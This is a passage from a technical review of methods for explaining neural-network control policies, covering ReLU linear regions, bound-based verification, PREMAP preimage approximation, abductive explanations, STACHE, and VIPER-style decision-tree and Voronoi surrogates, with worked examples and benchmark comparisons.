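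The absolute value causes another error. Suppose a policy outputs x for positive x and −x for negative x, which two ReLUs can compute. The response reverses at zero, but the cosine of the two vectors is −1, so the distance is 0 and the graph shows no difference. Logemann and Veith take the absolute value because a plane's normal vector can point either way. But the normal vector of the plane z = a·x + c is (a, −1), not (a, c). The normals of the two formulas are therefore (1, −1) and (−1, −1), which are perpendicular, so the distance would be 1.

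The cosine does not depend on length, so a formula and ten times that formula also have a distance of 0. The distance is undefined for a region whose formula is 0, like the middle region of the continuous thermostat.

The cosine distance even depends on the units. For a fan whose power is u = T up to 20 °C and u = 40 − T above that, the distance between the two formulas is 0.975. If the sensor reports kelvin instead, the constants become −273.15 and 313.15 and dominate both vectors. The distance then drops to about 0.0000001, although the fan behaves the same.

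The length of the change in slope avoids these errors if the inputs are first put on a comparable scale. For sudden changes of action, the slopes themselves may be more useful than the edges. Logemann and Veith assume that consecutive observations lie within a small distance ε of each other. The output can then change in one step by at most ε times the steepest slope between them. In the MountainCar run, this bound directs attention to the steep region at node 26 rather than to any edge.

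### The voltage controller

Logemann and Veith trained their solar-inverter controller to keep the voltages at ten buses, or connection points, of a standard medium-voltage test grid close to the nominal value of 1. The controller has only two regions, so its graph has two nodes, and a reader can skip the graph and read the formulas for active and reactive power in the region that holds almost all simulated observations. The experiment is therefore a weak test of the graph, and Logemann and Veith say the method still needs trials with larger observation spaces and more inputs and outputs.

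These are the weights in the main region, in order of bus number:

| Bus | Active power | Reactive power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.006 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.009 | −0.010 |
| 5 | −0.005 | 0.019 |
| 6 | 0.001 | −0.010 |
| 7 | −0.004 | −0.001 |
| 8 | −0.006 | 0.007 |
| 9 | 0.013 | −0.006 |
| 10 | 0.003 | −0.013 |
| 11 | −0.004 | 0.018 |
| Sum | 0.003 | 0.030 |

The inference that the agent has learned to identify its own bus also depends on the inverter being at bus 5. Logemann and Veith place it there in their text, but their plot of its setpoints labels it bus 4, which has a reactive-power weight of −0.010.

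The sums reveal more about the strategy than any single weight. The ten voltages rise and fall almost together, so positive and negative weights largely cancel. In the plotted observations, the voltages lie between about 1.03 and 1.11. If all ten rose by that full range of 0.08, the reactive-power output would increase by 0.0024 and the active-power output by about 0.0002, before the scaling that turns them into setpoints. (Because the printed weights are rounded, even the sign of the second number is uncertain.)

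The plotted setpoints confirm that the agent has essentially learned to hold a fixed setting. Over about a day and a half, reactive power stays between 0.735 and 0.743 megavars and active power between 1.8685 and 1.8688 megawatts. The reactive-power output does rise slightly with the voltage, but this may be the wrong reaction. If a higher output means that the inverter feeds more reactive power into the grid, it raises a voltage that is already too high.

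The exact formula makes this easy to see, but only within the box that Logemann and Veith considered, which spans the lowest to the highest recorded value of each voltage. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* points out that few ReLU boundaries are likely to cut through a small box, so there may be only two regions as much because the box is small as because the policy is simple.

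The result covers only combinations of voltages within the box. The scenario permits voltages from 0.8 to 1.2. In the simulation without the agent, some voltages leave that range, after which the bus is disconnected and its voltage drops to zero. If the box matches the plotted range, it excludes the case where all ten voltages are 0.95, which is permitted and physically plausible. To make a claim about all permitted voltages, an engineer would have to convert the network again with limits of 0.8 and 1.2 for every input, and might then find many more than two regions.

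## How can one region be proved without converting the whole network?

To find out whether a voltage controller ever reacts wrongly to high voltages, an engineer needs an answer about only one region, not a tree of the whole policy. The verifier used on the Turtlebot policies checked individual regions in this way. Many verifiers calculate bounds on the network's output that hold everywhere in the region, without listing the linear regions inside it.

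### Proof by bounds

The two-input policy with the four triangles is small enough to do this by hand. It computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), o = h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.25,

and goes left unless o is positive. Suppose the claim is that it goes left at every observation with x₁ between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.

The simplest form of bound propagation is interval arithmetic, which calculates the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities that enter it. Here x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 1, and x₁ − x₂ between 0.5 and 1.5. Neither is ever negative, so h₁ and h₂ have the same ranges. The output is largest if h₁ is as high and h₂ as low as possible:

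o ≤ 1 − 2 · 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25.

This bound is positive, so the proof fails, although the claim is true. The value h₁ = 1 occurs only at (1, 0), and h₂ = 0.5 occurs only at (0.5, 0). Interval arithmetic combines the two as if x₁ could be 1 and 0.5 at once.

Linear formulas keep track of the shared inputs. Both ReLUs are on throughout the box, so the eastern triangle's formula, o = −x₁ + 3x₂ + 0.25, applies. Its largest value in the box is −0.25, at (0.5, 0), so the agent goes left everywhere in the box.

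Now extend the box downwards, so that x₂ runs from −1 to 0. The input of the first ReLU then ranges from −0.5 to 1. Such a ReLU is called unstable, because it is on for some observations in the box and off for others, and no single formula replaces it. A relaxation encloses it between two straight lines instead. If its input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

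where α is any number from 0 to 1. For the first ReLU, the upper line is (2/3)(x₁ + x₂) + 1/3. The second ReLU is still on everywhere, so

o ≤ (2/3)(x₁ + x₂) + 1/3 − 2(x₁ − x₂) + 0.25 = −(4/3)x₁ + (8/3)x₂ + 7/12.

The right side is largest at (0.5, 0), where it is about −0.083. This is below zero, so the claim is proved for the taller box too. The true maximum of o is −0.25, so the relaxation overestimates it by about 0.17. Interval arithmetic again gives an upper bound of 0.25.

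A bound above zero doesn't decide the claim, since either the claim is false or the bound is too loose. The usual remedy is to split the region and bound each part separately. Cutting the first box at x₁ = 0.75 lets even interval arithmetic prove the claim, because the bounds are 0 and −0.25 and the agent still goes left when o is 0. A cut at x₂ = −0.25 does not help, because the bound for the upper half remains 0.25. A verifier can also cut along the line where an unstable ReLU switches. Once it has done this for every unstable ReLU, its formulas are exact, so it must reach an answer, but each cut can double the number of parts.

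Such a proof covers a single decision, not the steps that follow it.

### From an action back to its observations

In these examples, somebody had to propose a region first. One can also start from the action and ask for its preimage, the set of all observations in a given box at which the policy chooses it. For the action "left", this is the part of the left region that lies in the box. Two kinds of approximation bracket it:

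- An under-approximation contains only observations at which the agent goes left, but may miss some.
- An over-approximation contains every observation at which the agent goes left, but may include others.

An under-approximation supports the claim "in these places the agent certainly goes left", and an over-approximation supports "outside these places it never does". To show that an agent never takes a dangerous action in some region, an engineer needs an over-approximation of the places where it takes that action, and this must not overlap the region. An under-approximation isn't enough because it could leave out places in the region where the agent takes the action.

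The same linear bounds produce both. In the full square, where x₁ and x₂ each run from −1 to 1, both ReLUs are unstable, with inputs from −2 to 2. The upper line for h₁ is 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1, and with α = 1 the lower line for h₂ is x₁ − x₂. This gives

o ≤ −1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ + 1.25.

Wherever the right side is zero or less, the agent certainly goes left. These observations form a triangle that covers 69 percent of the true left region. With α = 0.5 the triangle would cover only 26 percent, and with α = 0 there would be no triangle, so α is worth tuning.

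The over-approximation requires a lower bound on o. The best choice of α gives o ≥ 2x₂ − 1.75, so the agent can go left only where x₂ is at most 0.875. This is true but nearly useless, because the strip where x₂ ≤ 0.875 is 2.6 times as large as the left region.

Cutting the square once, at x₂ = 0, raises the share that the under-approximation covers from 69 to 80.2 percent. Cutting it at x₁ = 0 instead raises the share to 79.5 percent. A cut along the first ReLU's switching line does best here, because it gives the whole left region at once, in the same two triangles that the exact conversion found.

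### PREMAP's loop

Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, built an algorithm that repeats these steps automatically. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, extended it to over-approximations and improved the choice of cuts. In the version that splits on inputs, PREMAP works as follows:

1. It computes linear bounds for the whole starting box and obtains one polytope. It then adjusts the α values step by step to make the polytope as large as possible, or as small as possible for an over-approximation.
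2. It draws random points to estimate how much volume lies between each polytope and the true preimage, and picks the box with the largest gap.
3. It tries halving this box along each input in turn and keeps the most promising cut.
4. It computes a new polytope for each half and puts the two in place of the old one.
5. It returns to step 2 until it reaches a target coverage or a limit on the number of rounds.

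The result is a list of non-overlapping polytopes. A user can stop the loop at any time, and the list will still be valid, only less precise. The random points do not weaken this guarantee, because they only guide the search, while the linear bounds determine what each polytope may contain. The coverage figure is an estimate, because the exact volume of the preimage is unknown.

Early in the search, an under-approximation is often empty, so every possible cut in step 3 gains zero volume and they all rank equally. PREMAP therefore also scores how close the sample points come to satisfying the conditions. On the reinforcement learning controllers, this extra score reduced the number of polytopes by 44 percent on average and the running time by 51 percent for under-approximations.

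### What PREMAP achieved on trained controllers

Zhang and colleagues tested PREMAP on three controllers, using one action and three boxes of increasing size for each. In CartPole the agent balances a pole, in LunarLander it lands a spacecraft, and in Dubinsrejoin it steers an aircraft into formation with a lead aircraft. Coverage is the ratio of the approximation's volume to the preimage's, and the target was 0.75 for under-approximations and 1.25 for over-approximations. PREMAP reached the target in every case. The table gives the results from the smallest box to the largest.

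| | CartPole | LunarLander | Dubinsrejoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Hidden ReLUs | 128 | 128 | 512 |
| Polytopes, under-approximation | 25 to 66 | 18 to 97 | 211 to 677 |
| Time, under-approximation | 13 to 31 s | 14 to 76 s | 183 to 590 s |
| Polytopes, over-approximation | 1 to 22 | 1 to 90 | 20 to 43 |
| Time, over-approximation | 2 to 11 s | 2 to 72 s | 19 to 42 s |

The individual polytopes are simpler than linear regions. CartPole has only two actions to compare, so each polytope is a box defined by eight limits on the inputs, with at most one slanted cut defined by an inequality. A linear region of the same network can need up to 128 inequalities. For Dubinsrejoin, each polytope has 16 limits and six inequalities, so the longest list contains almost 15,000 conditions. A computer can look up an observation in that list, but it is too long for a person to read in practice.

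All these results apply only to limited boxes of the observation space. The largest CartPole box allows a cart position from −1 to 1, a velocity from 0 to 2, a pole angle from −0.2 to 0 and an angular velocity from −2 to 0. A coverage of 0.75 also leaves a quarter of the "push left" observations in that box off the list. As the target coverage rises, the number of polytopes grows roughly in proportion for CartPole, but for Dubinsrejoin it increases steeply as the target approaches 1.

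PREMAP was compared with an exact method by Matoba and Fleuret on smaller networks. For a network with two inputs and 20 hidden ReLUs that assigns a vehicle to one of four parking lots, the exact method took 53 minutes on average to find a preimage and returned 13 polytopes. PREMAP covered 94.5 percent of the preimage with four polytopes in about a second. For a network with 21 hidden ReLUs that issues aircraft collision advisories, the exact method took 106 minutes and returned 131 polytopes, while PREMAP covered 91 percent with 15 polytopes in 11 seconds. The exact method could not handle the three controllers.

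These times reflect that particular exact method as much as exactness itself, since Chang and colleagues converted their small networks in under a minute. Full conversion may therefore still be practical for a policy with very few inputs, but probably not for one with eight inputs and 512 ReLUs.

Zhang and colleagues also ran Invprop, an earlier approximation method, on the controllers. In Dubinsrejoin, it had covered 44 percent of the preimage after six minutes, while PREMAP covered 76 percent in 13 seconds. They report better precision for PREMAP on every controller, but their own figures show that Invprop's over-approximation for CartPole was tighter, at 1.12 against 1.24. Invprop took 225 seconds and used 196 polytopes to produce it, compared with 6 seconds and 8 polytopes for PREMAP.

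A preimage is most useful when a property does not hold everywhere in a region. In one CartPole test, the standard verifier α,β-CROWN confirmed a property for angular velocities from −1.642 to −1.546. When the range extended to 0, the verifier correctly reported that the property no longer held everywhere. PREMAP returned two polytopes in which the property does hold, and together they covered 95 percent of the observations that satisfy it.

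Because the polytopes do not overlap, their volumes can be added up to give a number that supports a "mostly" claim. Another test used a box of states in which the cart is right of centre and moving right, and the pole leans slightly to the right while swinging left. Within 12 seconds, PREMAP found polytopes where the controller pushes left that together fill 90 percent of the box. This percentage measures how much of the box the polytopes cover, not how often the controller pushes left during a run.

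Halving boxes becomes impractical with hundreds of inputs, so PREMAP cut along ReLUs for a network that classifies 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. When every pixel could change by up to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, it covered 75 percent of the correctly classified variants of one image with 563 polytopes in six minutes. On the controllers, however, cutting along ReLUs produced far more polytopes than halving boxes, for example 106 instead of 3 in one CartPole test.

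### Widening the explanation of one decision

To understand one decision, a user does not need the whole preimage. In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) start from a single observation and look for a box around it in which the decision provably stays the same.

The method begins with an abductive explanation, a set of inputs that guarantees the decision as long as they keep their observed values, whatever values the other inputs take. The set must be minimal, meaning that removing any one input would break the guarantee.

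Their example is a program that grades students on a quiz Q, an exam X, homework H and an optional research project R, each marked from 0 to 10. The score is the larger of 0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H and R, and a score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. One student has Q = 5, X = 10, H = 5 and R = 8, and gets a B. Q = 5 and R = 8 are sufficient for that grade, because the project alone keeps the score at 8 or above, and full marks in the exam and homework would raise it only to 8.5.

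This explanation is correct but narrow, because it covers only students with exactly those two marks. An inflated abductive explanation replaces each value vⱼ with a set Eⱼ that contains it. If J is the set of inputs in the explanation and c the decision, then

for every x: if xⱼ is in Eⱼ for all j in J, the decision is c,

and no Eⱼ can grow any further without making this false. For the student, the result is "Q from 0 to 6.6 and R from 7 to 8.8". To find it, the algorithm moves one limit at a time in steps of 0.2, and after each step a solver checks whether any exception has appeared. The true limits are just under 6.67 for Q and just under 9 for R, so the step size costs a little of each range. Smaller steps would lose less but require more checks.

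### Why the order of widening matters

The algorithm widens one input fully before starting on the next, which can leave little room to widen the later ones. This can matter a lot, as the two-input policy shows. At the observation (0.8, −0.3) the agent goes left, but neither input alone guarantees that action, so the explanation needs both.

If x₁ comes first, with x₂ held at −0.3, it can fall to −0.175 and rise to 1. Then x₂ can fall to −1 but cannot rise at all, because at x₁ = −0.175 any higher value would make the agent go right. If x₂ comes first, with x₁ held at 0.8, it can range from −1 to about 0.183. After that, x₁ can rise to 1 but cannot fall. The same decision therefore has two explanations:

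- left, because x₁ ≥ −0.175 and x₂ ≤ −0.3;
- left, because x₁ ≥ 0.8 and x₂ ≤ 0.183.

Both boxes are correct, and neither can grow in any direction. But the first covers 56 percent of the left region and the second only 16 percent. A reader who sees only the second would wrongly conclude that the agent needs a high x₁ to go left. The largest possible box, with x₁ ≥ 0.0625 and x₂ ≤ −0.0625, covers 60 percent, and neither order produces it.

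*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) addresses both the step size and the order. Its first method, Onestep, uses a solver to find the nearest value of the input at which the decision could change, and sets the limit just short of it, rather than approaching the limit in small steps. For a ReLU network this is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a 0-or-1 variable that records whether it is on or off, so the solver can search the activation patterns without anyone having to list them.

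Their second method, Twostep, also makes the widening less greedy. On the first pass, it moves each limit only part of the way, for example half the possible distance. On the second pass, it widens every input as far as it can still go. For (0.8, −0.3), halving the distances gives a box that covers 60 percent of the left region if x₁ comes first, which is almost exactly the best possible. If x₂ comes first, the share rises from 16 to 41 percent, so the order still matters, but much less than without halving.

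Twostep's explanations do not always cover more than Onestep's. At the observation (0.8, 0.1), with x₁ first, Onestep's box has an area of 0.495 and Twostep's has an area of 0.434. In the experiments, Twostep's explanations for a simple linear classifier on one of the 12 data sets covered fewer data points than Onestep's in 89 cases, more in 60 and the same number in 154.

On most data sets, Twostep did as well or better on average. The largest gain was 73 percent, for a neural network that identifies types of glass, but an explanation still covered only 2.5 data points on average, up from 1.5. Twostep took about half a second per explanation there, instead of a third of a second. For a data set with 34 inputs, both methods covered 1.01 points on average, so almost every explanation applied only to the case it explained. Boxes in many dimensions have the same problem when they summarise linear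 regions.

Neither paper tested a reinforcement learning policy. Izza and colleagues used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on 38 data sets. Their method took an average of 7 seconds per explanation and widened the explanations in all but three data sets. Rocha Filho and colleagues used linear classifiers and neural networks with at most 34 hidden ReLUs. A policy that picks from a short list of actions is formally a classifier of observations, so the definitions apply to it unchanged. It is not known whether the solvers can handle the 128 or 512 ReLUs of the controllers above. An agent that sets a continuous quantity would also require replacing "the decision is c" with a condition such as "the power stays between 40 and 50 percent".

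### Searching outwards without looking inside the network

Bounds and solvers need the network's weights. *STACHE* only needs to be able to ask the policy for its action in any given state, but in return it requires a state made of discrete variables. The user declares each variable numerical, such as a coordinate, or categorical, such as a colour. The distance between two states s and t is then

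d(s, t) = the sum of |sⱼ − tⱼ| over the numerical variables + the number of categorical variables that differ.

Two states are neighbours if they are one unit apart. The search spreads from neighbour to neighbour as long as the action stays the same. When it reaches a state with a different action, it records that state as a counterfactual, a changed state that would have changed the decision, and goes no further in that direction. The search visits states in order of distance, so the first counterfactuals it finds are the smallest changes that alter the action. For very large regions, a shortened version stops once it has found all of these nearest counterfactuals.

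One of the tests is Taxi, a small grid world with 500 states in which the agent must pick up a passenger at one of four landmarks and deliver them to another. The paper examines the agent before training, halfway through and at the end. In the first test state, the taxi is at the passenger's location, so the right action is to pick them up.

| Training | Action at the passenger's location | Region | Action on the way to the passenger | Region |
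|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | north, into a wall | 9 states | not reported | not reported |
| Half | pick up | 3 states | north, the wrong way | 1 state |
| Full | pick up | 3 states | south | 125 states |

The three pickup states differ only in the destination, which doesn't matter during pickup. If the taxi or the passenger is somewhere else, the agent drives instead. In all 125 states where the trained agent heads south, the taxi is in the upper part of the grid. The paper concludes that regions shrink with training for actions that require precision and grow for navigation.

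This conclusion rests on very few test states, and the first and last rows of each comparison concern different actions. The nine states are those in which an untrained agent drives north. The three pickup states form a different region that replaced this one, so the comparison does not show a region shrinking.

The search also misses most of the states in which a correct agent picks up a passenger. There are 12 such states, with four landmarks and three possible destinations for each. Moving the pickup to another landmark means changing both the taxi's and the passenger's location, but the search changes one variable at a time, and a correct agent would drive in every state in between. The region around one pickup therefore contains only three of the 12.

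### What the user's choice of variables does to a region

The region is exact only relative to the variables the user has chosen. The faulty thermostat heats below 19 °C and again above 35 °C, and its sensor reports whole degrees from 0 to 45. If temperature is a numerical variable, a search from 18 °C finds the 19 readings from 0 to 18. If the user declares it categorical, every other reading is one step away, so the search also finds the ten readings from 36 to 45. The policy is the same in both cases, but the fault appears only in the categorical search.

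The number of states in a region also depends on the step size. The "do nothing" region from 19 to 23 °C contains five readings in whole degrees and 41 in tenths of a degree, so the sizes of two regions are comparable only if both searches used the same variables and steps. For a sensor with continuous values, the search would check only the chosen grid points and could miss a different action between them. A proof by bounds would rule this out. A finer grid reduces the risk but multiplies the number of states to check. With pixel inputs, a reader would learn very little from a list of pixel changes that leave the action the same.

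### Is a large region a good sign?

In its second set of tests, *STACHE* interprets the size of a region as a measure of how reliable a decision is. The tests use MiniGrid, where an agent has to reach a goal in a small empty room. In one state the agent moves forward, and the region around this decision contains 16 states that form a kind of corridor. In another state it also moves forward, but the region has only two states, and the agent would turn right if it were one cell further up. The paper interprets this small region as brittleness and a lack of confidence.

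However, the pickup region in Taxi has only three states, and the paper interprets its small size as precision. Size alone does not show which interpretation is correct. It also does not measure confidence, because the search records only which action the policy chooses, not how narrowly that action beat the others. A large region can also be a fault, since an agent that always drives south in Taxi has a region of 500 states but never delivers a passenger.

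A better test compares the region with the one a correct policy would have around the same state. For the pickup, the correct region has three states, and the trained agent's region matches it. For the forward move in MiniGrid, the paper does not list the neighbouring states where moving forward would also be correct, so the agent's two-state region may be too small or exactly right.

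## What is lost when regions are learned from samples?

A surrogate tree comes with no proof that it matches the policy, because the program that builds it has only a list of observations and the policy's action for each.

Suppose an engineer queries the thermostat at ten temperatures. It heats at 15.0, 16.4, 17.5 and 18.2 °C, does nothing at 19.4, 20.5, 21.8 and 22.6 °C, and cools at 24.0 and 26.0 °C. CART, the standard algorithm for fitting decision trees, tries every threshold between neighbouring readings and calculates how mixed the actions are on either side. A common measure is the Gini impurity,

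1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²),

where p_k is the share of readings in the group that have action k. It is zero if all the actions are the same. For all ten readings together it is 1 − (0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.64. A threshold between 18.2 and 19.4 brings the average over the two groups, weighted by their size, down to 0.27, while one between 22.6 and 24.0 only brings it down to 0.40. CART therefore starts with the lower threshold and then splits the warmer group at the upper one. Most software puts each threshold halfway between the two readings, which gives 18.8 and 23.3.

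The true thresholds are 19 and 23, and more readings would bring the tree closer to them. But the tree also assigns "cool" to 40 °C, although the hottest reading was 26 °C. If this is the faulty thermostat, which heats above 35 °C, the tree is wrong there, and it doesn't show that its output above 26 °C is a guess.

### VIPER: the tree acts and the network corrects it

Sampling is harder when the agent's actions influence what it observes next. A tree fitted to the network's runs may make a small mistake that leads the agent into a situation the network never reached. The tree has no data for that situation, so it is likely to make another mistake. An earlier method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), deals with this by putting the tree in control and recording what the network would have done at each observation.

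Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added a way to concentrate on the decisions that matter. Much of the later work builds on their algorithm, VIPER, or compares itself with it, and *MAVIPER* (2022) extends it to several agents. VIPER works as follows:

1. It runs the network for a number of episodes and stores each observation with the network's action.
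2. It draws a weighted sample from all the stored pairs and fits a tree to it with CART.
3. It runs the tree, and stores each observation the tree reaches with the action the network would have taken there.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds and returns the tree that performed best in cross-validation.

The weight of a state s is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum taken over all actions a.

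Q(s, a) is the expected future reward if the agent starts with action a, and V(s) is the expected reward if it follows the network from the start. The weight w(s) is therefore the most expected reward the agent could lose through one wrong action. In a state whose two actions are worth 9.8 and 9.7, the weight is 0.1. In a state where they are worth 9.8 and 1.8, it is 8, so VIPER draws the second state 80 times as often. When the network always takes its highest-valued action, w(s) equals the ΔQ that Clifford F and colleagues use to rank trajectories.

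Bastani and colleagues justify the weight by showing that the return the tree loses compared with the network equals the sum of V(s) − Q(s, tree's action) over the states the tree visits. Counting wrong actions can give a very different result. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The best prize lies behind an exit just before the left end, and a slightly smaller prize lies at the right end. Under the network's policy, the agent walks left and takes the exit.

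Suppose the corridor extends 99 steps in each direction and the best prize is worth 300. A policy that always goes left agrees with the network in 99 of the 100 positions it passes through, but it misses the exit and gets nothing. A policy that always goes right gets more than 299, even though it agrees with the network in only one of its 100 positions.

In Atari Pong, with the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as inputs instead of the screen image, VIPER's tree matched the network's perfect score of 21. The tree had 769 nodes, 385 of them leaves, while unweighted DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. In a version of CartPole where the cart also has to move to the right, a tree with one test and two leaves was enough for the maximum return.

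The theory has two gaps. The proof that weighting limits the lost return applies to learning algorithms with guarantees that no tree-learning algorithm has, so VIPER is a heuristic. Also, many networks have no Q-function, and for these VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action. The weight then reflects how unlikely the network is to choose an action, which may differ from how much return the action would lose.

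*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that the trees do not achieve the best possible return for their size. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a person can look up the rule behind any decision in a deep VIPER tree, but cannot work through the whole tree to predict what the agent will do.

### Slanted boundaries with fewer regions

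Every region of a VIPER tree is a box, because each test uses one variable. For example, an agent might heat whenever T + 0.1U is below 20, where T is the indoor temperature and U the outdoor temperature. The single test "T below 19" misclassifies 3.3 percent of the area within the sensor ranges. A staircase-shaped boundary with ten steps reduces this to 0.33 percent but needs 20 leaves, and each further halving of the error doubles the number of leaves. A tree that could test T + 0.1U directly would make no errors with only two leaves.

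Lopez-Miguel and colleagues look for such slanted tests with ORCAID, whose leaves hold linear formulas. To split a set of samples, the algorithm first reduces the inputs to a few combined dimensions. It then lays many planes through randomly chosen sample points and fits a separate linear formula to the actions on each side of each plane. It keeps the plane with the lowest value of

(n_L / N) · MSE_L + (n_R / N) · MSE_R,

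where n_L and n_R are the numbers of samples on the two sides, N is their total, and MSE is the mean squared error of the formula on that side. If this error is still too large, an evolutionary search adjusts the plane. Afterwards, the algorithm removes inputs that barely affect a formula and merges neighbouring leaves if one formula fits both well enough. The whole procedure runs in a DAgger loop.

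For MountainCar, two rules achieve the same return as the original agent. The force is 0.8x + 0.4 in one region and 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9 in the other, where x is the position and v the velocity. ORCAID scales its inputs to between 0 and 1, so the first formula is always positive and pushes the car right, while the second is always negative and pushes it left. The boundary is harder to read because the first region consists of all observations that meet at least one of three conditions, and these conditions can combine position and velocity.

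Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ORCAID on nine simulated tasks, from MountainCar to the running task HalfCheetah, and averaged the results over nine runs per task. ORCAID kept at least as much of the original return as the other surrogates on every task except HalfCheetah, where Cubist, an older rule learner, kept slightly more with a larger model. Ordinary trees and another rule method sometimes kept less than 75 percent. They measure model size by the number of parameters, and the main text gives the number of ORCAID's regions only for MountainCar.

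In the paper, six large language models also rated how understandable the rules are, answering 15 questions about each surrogate on a scale from 1 to 5. ORCAID's rules averaged 4.3 for MountainCar, against 2.1 for an ordinary tree. For the two most complex tasks, the ordinary tree scored slightly higher, with 2.8 against 2.6 for Hopper and 3.0 against 2.6 for HalfCheetah. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave a survey of people, and a check of whether people agree with the models, to future work, so the scores are weak evidence that people would understand the rules.

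The team also ran a more practical test of whether the rules help to improve the agent. They mirrored rules, for example turning a rule for leaning left into one for leaning right, and let the new rules override the network in the mirrored region. With a double pendulum, 38 percent of attempts raised the return, by up to 5 percent. These gains reveal weaknesses in the original network, because an optimal policy could not have improved.

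### Regions around reference points

A group in Brussels defines regions by stored reference points, without tests. The linear formula of the nearest point determines the action. With ordinary straight-line distance, the border between two neighbouring regions is a flat surface halfway between their points, so each region, called a Voronoi cell, is convex.

The method in *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* starts with one reference point and trains its formula on runs of the original agent. At regular intervals it goes through a run again and compares the formula's actions with the agent's. If the average error within a region exceeds a limit and the current observation is far enough from the old reference point, that observation becomes a new one. It also merges neighbouring regions whose formulas have nearly the same weights.

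On MountainCar, the best partition had 32 regions, and its average return over all repetitions matched the original agent's, at about 93.5. In SimpleGoal, an agent crosses a square to reach a corner and loses 10 points if it falls into a pit in the middle. The best partition there had 13 regions, and its average return over all repetitions was 12.7, against 16.6 for the original agent. The medians were closer, at 15.4 and 17.0. More than one run in eight was an outlier, with an average return of −8.0 among the outliers. The paper's "coverage" of 86 percent for this task is the share of runs that were not outliers, rather than a share of the observation space.

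The paper suggests that the area around the pit needs more regions. The training data may also have contributed, because they come only from runs of the original agent. Unlike data from a DAgger loop, they include no corrections for the states that the partition's own mistakes lead to.

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* clusters the observations where the formula's action has the lowest Q-values and adds reference points at the cluster centres. The table compares this with a variant that places new points at random. Each figure is an average over 20 runs.

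| Task | Original return | Return, guided by Q | Regions | Return, random | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| MountainCar | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

With guidance, the method needs far fewer regions for a similar return, but it still loses more than a quarter of the return in BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot has to walk. One reason may be that it selects observations by the value of the formula's action, not by how much worse that action is than the original agent's. Suppose the formula's action is worth 1.9 and the agent's 2 at one observation, and 30 and 50 at another. The method would refine the first, where the loss is 0.1, rather than the second, where it is 20. VIPER's weight avoids this problem by subtracting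 one value from the other.

A version for MountainCar with only three regions lets a reader see how the force depends on the car's position x and velocity v. In the middle region, which covers the bottom of the valley, the force is −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567. At the region's reference point, where x is −0.573 and the car stands still, this is about −0.5, so the force pushes the car left. Once the car moves right faster than about 0.013 units per step, the force becomes positive and adds to its speed. In the region further right, the force is always 1.

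The borders are less informative. The three regions are nearly parallel strips, largely because of the units. Position varies over a range of 1.8 and velocity over only 0.14, so velocity hardly affects which point is nearest. If velocity were in other units, the same three points would produce different regions. In BipedalWalker, which has 24 inputs and about 117 regions, describing one region exactly can take more than 100 inequalities, each with 24 weights. Both papers acknowledge that their borders are hard to interpret.

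### Where the trees fall short

VIPER's returns look less impressive when the trees must be small. *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) limited them to a depth of six tests, and so to at most 64 leaves. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) allowed up to 1,024 leaves and fitted its trees to a large set of the network's observation-action pairs.

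| Task | Study | Network's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Hu and colleagues | 500 | 500 |
| DoorKey | Hu and colleagues | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| LunarLander | Hu and colleagues | 283 | 164 |
| CartPole | Ringer and Tokic | 500 | 488 |
| LunarLander | Ringer and Tokic | 149 | 233 |
| Walker2d | Ringer and Tokic | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| HalfCheetah | Ringer and Tokic | 8,898 | 5,023 |

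In DoorKey, an agent in a grid world has to fetch a key and open a door to reach its goal. Hu and colleagues' results come from three training runs per task. They also had little reason to put much effort into tuning VIPER, since it competes with their own method.

The DiPRL method trains a short program with slanted tests directly on the task instead of imitating a network. It reached 0.95 in DoorKey and 260 in LunarLander. In CartPole, it found a program with one slanted test and two regions that achieves the maximum score. Small sets of regions can therefore solve these tasks, and the loss comes from imitating the network with boxes. However, DiPRL's program doesn't explain the behavior of the network in the first row of the comparison.

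In Ringer and Tokic's LunarLander test, the tree scored 84 points more than the network it imitated. They suggest that the network was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. That would help anyone who wants a better controller, but it casts doubt on the tree as an explanation of the network, because a tree that scores so much higher must behave differently in ways that matter. Hu and colleagues also found a tree outscoring its network on one task for a simulated four-legged robot, where VIPER's tree scored 329 and the network 174.

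The size limit probably explains part of the loss on the running tasks. Bastani and colleagues also fitted a tree to a HalfCheetah network. It kept 96 percent of the network's return but needed 9,757 nodes. Their network was much weaker, with a return of 4,189, so the two results are not directly comparable.

### Pruning removes rarely used regions

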